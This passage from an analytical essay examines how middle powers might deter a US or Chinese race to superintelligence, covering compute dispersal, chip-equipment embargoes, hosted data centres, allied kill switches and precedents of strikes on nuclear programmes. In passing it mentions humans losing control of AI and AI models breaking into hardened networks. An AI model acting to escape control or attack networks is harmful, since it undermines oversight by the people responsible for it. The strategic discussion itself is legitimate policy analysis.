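| Russia and China | Weaker Russian threat | Russia left mainly with hacking | Mutual, though China could do more economic harm |
| Japan, South Korea or Taiwan and China | None | None | One-way, from China, unless the United States joins in |
| Iran and the United States | None | None | One-way, from the United States, though Iran could hurt the Gulf states |

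Spreading compute over many sites most hinders the attacker with fewer weapons. If the United States spread its compute evenly over 100 sites, Russia would have to destroy 61 of them to cause a six-month delay in the simplest case. Russia has 300 to 600 cruise missiles, or only five to ten for each of those 61 sites, before any losses. The United States would have to hit 22 out of 100 equal sites in China, a large campaign but within its means. Dispersal would hinder hackers less if one company ran all the sites from the same network.

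Burying compute protects it from most conventional missiles, whose warheads are too small to reach deep underground. The main conventional weapon that can is the American heavy penetrating bomb, which B-2s dropped on Iran's buried nuclear sites in June 2025. An underground data centre still needs electricity and cooling from outside, so an attacker could interrupt its work by cutting these off, without destroying the chips. Frontier data centres are also hard to bury because of their heat and size, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so compute would probably move underground slowly.

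The situation can become unstable before a state has lost all its options. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if even some rivals could no longer use hacking or sabotage, or could not do enough damage with them, they might see few other ways to survive. Russia would be in this position before China, and China before the United States.

More pairs of states could deter each other by threatening punishment than by threatening sabotage, because punishment doesn't require the ability to attack the AI project itself. China and Russia could each threaten American power and water supplies, and the United States could threaten either country's economy or armed forces. But each could also retaliate if punished, and a state that expected a project to give it lasting dominance might accept a great deal of harm.

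## Do weaker states gain any protection?

Weaker states can gain some protection, but most of it depends on decisions that stronger states make. Portugal would benefit if the United States and China held each other back, and Japan benefits from American bombers, but neither could preserve these arrangements if the United States or China changed course. Weaker states have more control over what they sell to the leading states, such as chip-making machines, though this gives them leverage mainly in the early years of a project. Stronger states could stop most frontier projects that weaker states began themselves.

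### Restraint between the great powers

If threats of sabotage persuaded both the American and Chinese governments to slow their AI projects, every other country would be safer from sudden domination and from an accident in a rushed project, even if it had threatened no one.

That safety would last only while both threats worked, and China's is already doubtful. If each threat had a 90% chance of holding in any given year, independently of the other, both would hold for five years only about 35% of the time. If one power buried its compute and secured its networks well enough, it could race ahead, and countries that had relied on the standoff would have nothing of their own to replace it.

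The standoff could also end in a bargain. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and limiting the most dangerous research. Weaker states would gain a great deal if this prevented superintelligence, and they would keep access to today's AI applications. But the two leaders would probably have the most influence over the rules. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Article XII acknowledges a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail, but most states would be unable to carry out such operations.

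The two powers could also make a more selfish bargain, agreeing to tolerate each other's projects and share the proceeds. Other countries could not block it by threatening sabotage, because they have no credible threat.

### Relying on an ally

American allies can hope that the United States would stop a dangerous Chinese project. But American cyber and strike capability does not protect them from an American project, and most of the leading projects are American.

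A middle power can ally itself with one superpower and hope that superpower wins the AI race, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must get overwhelming AI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals and continue to respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 66% of the time. At 70% each, it would succeed 24% of the time.

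Allies also become dependent on their patron long before superintelligence exists. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, gives the example of Planet Labs, an American satellite company that withheld images of Iran and the surrounding region at the White House's request. She also warns of a "soft kill switch", where a supplier could slow a model's responses or quietly substitute an older version, and deny it. An ally whose armed forces relied on American AI would find it hard to threaten the United States.

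European countries could instead look to France for protection, since it has nuclear weapons, though no frontier AI project. In March 2026 President Macron offered selected European partners closer nuclear cooperation. But Fried points out in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* that France still refuses any binding commitment, so Poland and the Baltic states have no firmer guarantee than before.

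### The French doctrine

France built its own nuclear force because de Gaulle doubted the American guarantee, which he argued in 1959 had lost credibility once the Soviet Union could match the United States in nuclear weapons. General Pierre Gallois developed the theory of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. France could never match the Soviet arsenal, but it only needed to be able to do more damage than France was worth to an invader. De Gaulle summed this up in 1963 by saying that deterrence is "proportional to the stake".

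Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, argues that a weak state can deter a strong one when the strong state values the conquest less than the damage the weak state can inflict. If the conquest is worth *W*, and the weak state would retaliate with probability *r* and do damage *D*, the attacker holds back when *r·D* is greater than *W*. Because a weak state is a small prize, less expected damage is enough to deter an attack on it.

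A weaker state can deter an invasion with a relatively small threat because conquering it is worth little, but it loses this advantage when it tries to stop an AI project that could give a rival dominance over everyone. Suppose conquering France is worth 10 units to an attacker and France would retaliate with probability 0.5. France then needs to threaten damage of more than 20 units. If a superintelligence project is worth 100 units and costs another 20 to finish, France would have to threaten more than 160 units of damage to stop it, with the same forces and the same probability of retaliation.

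The doctrine works better as a defence against a state that already has superintelligence. France could threaten retaliation if that state tried to take French territory or overthrow the French government, and the attacker would again have only France to gain. This would protect France's independence without giving it any control over the AI project.

French nuclear weapons would also have to survive an attack. Fried writes that France has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since the 1970s. An attacker that found every submarine at sea, and hit the bases and airfields at the same time, could in principle disarm the country. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that such attacks have always been very difficult because the attacker must destroy everything. It adds that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly.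 A commentary from LawAI calls the survival of nuclear deterrence the most important geostrategic question about AI, ahead of who develops AI first.

### Iran and the doctrine without nuclear weapons

Gallois's doctrine rests on what he called the equalising power of the atom, as Theatrum Belli's *La sanctuarisation du territoire national par l'atome* explains. If a country fires 20 missiles and the enemy has a 90% chance of intercepting each one, two get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 88%. Two missiles could destroy two cities if they carry nuclear warheads, but would probably damage only a few buildings if they carry conventional ones.

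Without nuclear weapons, Iran tried to deter stronger opponents. The Greek think tank ELIAMEP (2026) describes a strategy of making the losses needed for victory too high, using cheap drones and missiles, allied armed groups and the threat to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States and Israel attacked anyway, in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

Asadian describes how Iran's threat of retaliation weakened in *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, but advance warning helped to prevent American deaths. In April 2024 it launched more than 200 missiles and drones at Israel, which shot down most of them with help from allies. Iran had shown that it would retaliate, but also that its enemies could tolerate the damage. Its regional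 partners then grew weaker, and in June 2025 they did little to help it.

Iran's threat to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz has been more effective. About 23.2 million barrels of oil and refined products passed through the strait each day in the first half of 2025, and Iran can raise the cost of shipping without closing the strait completely. But Asadian notes that Iran's own exports use the same route, and that repeated disruption encourages Gulf states to build pipelines around it. The threat also failed to prevent the February attack, so it is too early to say whether it will deter the next one.

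A weak state without nuclear weapons therefore needs to control something that its opponents cannot easily intercept or replace. Few countries border a strait like Hormuz, but several hold a similar position in the AI chip supply chain.

### Chip-making equipment

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends this kind of specialisation as one way for a middle power to gain influence. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, also advises governments to build their economic and foreign policy around bottlenecks.

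If ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines, those already in factories would keep working. Suppose this froze American chip supply at its current rate, when compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year. A project that needed twice today's compute would arrive about four months late, and one that needed ten times today's compute would arrive about seven years late. Better chip designs and new suppliers would shorten the seven-year delay considerably. ASML could do more damage by also refusing to service machines it had already sold.

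An embargo, like an attack on chip factories, has to come early. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a few years, which would leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea with much less to withhold. The Dutch government would also have to expect retaliation, and ASML depends on American parts, including the light source for its most advanced machines.

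Several countries could act together to make retaliation harder. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up by the same team, proposes an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. By common estimates, the European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services. If a country continued dangerous research, they would jointly escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation.

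In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence against such research. To act on it, they would need the ability to strike distant targets, and middle powers have at best a few submarines and some regional missiles. The proposal acknowledges that even economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed total victory was close.

### Hosting data centres

A country that hosts an American data centre can disable it without missiles, because it controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that middle powers build secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would also gain a stronger bargaining position with the US government.

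Host states would need a very large share of the compute to stop a project. In the simplest case, they would have to shut down about 61% of American capacity to cause a six-month delay. Stargate UAE might amount to about 5% in 2028. A host is therefore more likely to win better terms from a company than a veto over its project.

The US government also keeps some control over what happens in these buildings. Gupta notes that the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner that negotiated its position carefully, but warns that countries which align with a superpower have few options if its priorities change. They may also share its enemies, as the UAE did when Iran attacked data centres there in 2026.

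### Off-switches on American data centres

Forethought's boldest proposal would give allied middle powers kill switches on data centres inside the United States. These allies would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. If it withdrew that access, they could destroy the data centres. The essay credits the AI Futures Project with the idea and mentions a related proposal to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

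An off-switch would let a state disable a data centre without getting past oceans, guards and firewalls, because the target agrees to install the switch. The Netherlands has no missile that could reach Memphis from Dutch soil, but a working switch would give it a nearly certain way to disable a data centre there. Its threat might also be believable, because an ally that had already lost access to American AI would have less to lose by using the switch, though it would still have to fear retaliation.

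But the target can also withdraw its consent. The United States would be most willing to accept switches while it needed allied chips. The allies would need the switches most after that, when the United States might have enough chips to build a secret data centre without one. The allies would need inspectors at the sites and a rule that tampering with one switch is grounds for using the others.

Forethought argues that the United States would agree because it needs its allies to beat China. These allies supply chips, chip-making equipment, and diplomatic and military support, which they could offer to China if they lost access to American AI. Forethought acknowledges that selling chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States is far outside what politicians would consider today. Allied governments might become more open to it if they came to see access to frontier AI as a matter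 of national survival.

American officials would worry about mistakes and misuse. Requiring several allies to act together would reduce both risks. Suppose five allies hold switches and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly trying to use one during the agreement.

| Allies needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of a shutdown if the United States breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
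| Any one of five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of five | 1% | 94% |
| All five | Almost zero | 33% |

The last column assumes that each ally has an 80% chance of acting if the United States breaks the deal. Requiring three of the five gives the allies a strong threat at little risk to the United States. Real allies would consult one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and one false report could mislead them all.

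Hackers would be a harder problem. AI models can already take over hardened test networks cheaply, so a switch connected to the internet would be an obvious target for China or Russia. A switch that needed a person on site would be safer, but American police could arrest that person.

If the allies lost their leverage anyway, Forethought would want the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system. Forethought concedes that this could mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might find insane, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the arrangement.

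### Stronger states can stop weaker states' projects

Nuclear programmes are the best precedent for what might happen if a weaker state tried to build frontier AI itself. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Governments considered other attacks but decided against them. The table gives some of the best-known cases.

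| Programme | Opponent | What the opponent did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | Considered strikes and sabotage | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq never built a bomb |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Planned a raid but called it off | Pakistan built the bomb |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Considered strikes, then made a deal | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
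| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bombed the al-Kibar reactor | Syria bulldozed the remains |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Bombed its main nuclear sites | Iran still insists on enriching uranium |

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, explain this pattern by relative power and alliances. A state builds the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It has the opportunity when its opponents would lose more from a preventive war than from letting the programme succeed. Strong conventional forces or a powerful ally increase the losses opponents would suffer in such a war. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a relatively weak state getting the bomb without a nuclear ally committed to retaliating for a preventive attack. They place China, Pakistan and North Korea among states with loose allies, whereas Iraq and Iran had no such protection.

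Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* puts more emphasis on the attacker's fear of the programme. It studies cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who accepted serious consequences if they found the programme threatening enough. However, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe.

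Both findings are discouraging for a weak state with a frontier AI project. Its rivals would have strong reason to fear superintelligence, and it could impose few losses on an attacker. Its project would probably also be at only one or two sites. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single critical facility, so Israel needed only one successful raid in each country. American capacity, by contrast, is spread over dozens of sites.

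A project that is close to success is in particular danger. By October 2023 Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how Iranian officials then threatened, for the first time, to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. This seems to have helped at first, but during 2024 Iran's leaders increasingly saw the programme as a vulnerability, and it eventually led to the attack they feared. A state months away from superintelligence would be in a similar position, because it would alarm its rivals before it had anything to defend itself with.

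The record also shows that bombing a project does not always end it. A Belfer Center brief warns that attacks can drive a nuclear programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Even after the 2026 war, enrichment remained non-negotiable for Iran, according to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026). But a weak state might find an AI project harder to restart, because hardly any country can make its own advanced AI chips, whereas Iran can make its own centrifuges.

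An American ally would have less reason to fear being bombed. In Fuhrmann's survey, every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, and he considers it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked Britain's in the 1950s. The United States has other ways to stop an ally. Debs and Monteiro find that threatening to withdraw protection works against allies that are weak compared with their adversaries, while stronger allies must be persuaded with firmer commitments.

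Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could combine their resources to challenge American and Chinese dominance. Their project would probably still need American-designed chips, and Russian missiles could reach any site in Europe. But Russia would have to attack property shared by several countries, perhaps including a nuclear power, and this would protect the project better than any non-nuclear member could alone.

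### The pessimistic model of middle powers' options

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers cannot compete in the AI race or deter it on their own, so their security depends entirely on factors outside their control. Unless international coordination stops the race, the paper predicts one of three outcomes: a superpower dominates the world, a trailing superpower starts a war to avoid defeat, or humans lose control of AI.

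The evidence on reach supports most of this. No middle power acting alone has enough missiles or hackers to delay an American or Chinese project by six months, and only a few could slow one by withholding supplies. The word "entirely" is slightly too strong, though, because a supplier has some influence while its products are hard to replace, and France can still defend its own territory.

The paper also argues that a middle power's nuclear red lines would be hazy, and "terminal" instead of incremental, which would make deterrence very shaky. French doctrine does have some intermediate steps, and Fried describes how France can put its nuclear aircraft on alert, launch and recall them, and fire a single warning shot before a larger attack. But the red lines would still be hazy. A French president would have to say which advance at an American company justified nuclear war, and then persuade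 Washington that France meant it.

The prediction that a trailing superpower would attack at the last minute needs more qualification. Even if China bombed data centres, it would struggle to delay an American project by six months. It might still attack out of desperation. But if its leaders recognised how little they could achieve, a great-power war would be less likely, and the United States would also be less likely to show restraint. Middle powers would then face a greater risk of American dominance or of an American AI accident.

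### A nuclear power, an ally and a small unaligned state

The differences between weaker states are easiest to see by comparing France, Japan and Zambia.

| Possible protection | France | Japan | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint between the great powers | Benefits while it lasts | Benefits while it lasts | Benefits while it lasts |
| An ally's reach | Useful, except against the ally | Vital, except against the ally | None |
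| Its own threats | Nuclear retaliation for an attack on France | Limited damage to Chinese chip factories | None |
| Supplies and hosting | Some | Chip-making machines and materials | Minerals, especially copper |
| Safety of its own frontier project | Dangerous to bomb, but vulnerable to a chip embargo | Depends on American support | Easy to stop |

France has the best protection against direct attack. According to Fried, it makes its own warheads, missiles and submarines and does not depend on other countries for nuclear material. Britain is in a weaker position against the United States because it leases American missiles. Neither country could use its nuclear weapons to gain access to frontier AI, since a threat of nuclear war over a cancelled contract would not be believable.

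Japan has more to bargain with. While its chip-making supplies still mattered, it could offer them, along with a promise not to start a rival project, in return for guaranteed access to American AI. Some allies received firmer security commitments in a similar exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. If the talks failed, Japan would still need American forces to protect it from China.

Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities itself. Zambia would have even less chance against an AI project in Tennessee. Buying AI from several suppliers would make it less dependent on any one, but Chatham House thinks this suits countries with deep technical expertise, such as Singapore and Japan. Zambia has little that a great power would fight over and no frontier project to attack, which protects it from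 sabotage but not from whatever a superintelligent system elsewhere might do. It would gain more from joining a coalition of middle powers, although its economy is less than 0.1% of world GDP and it would have little influence over when the coalition acted.
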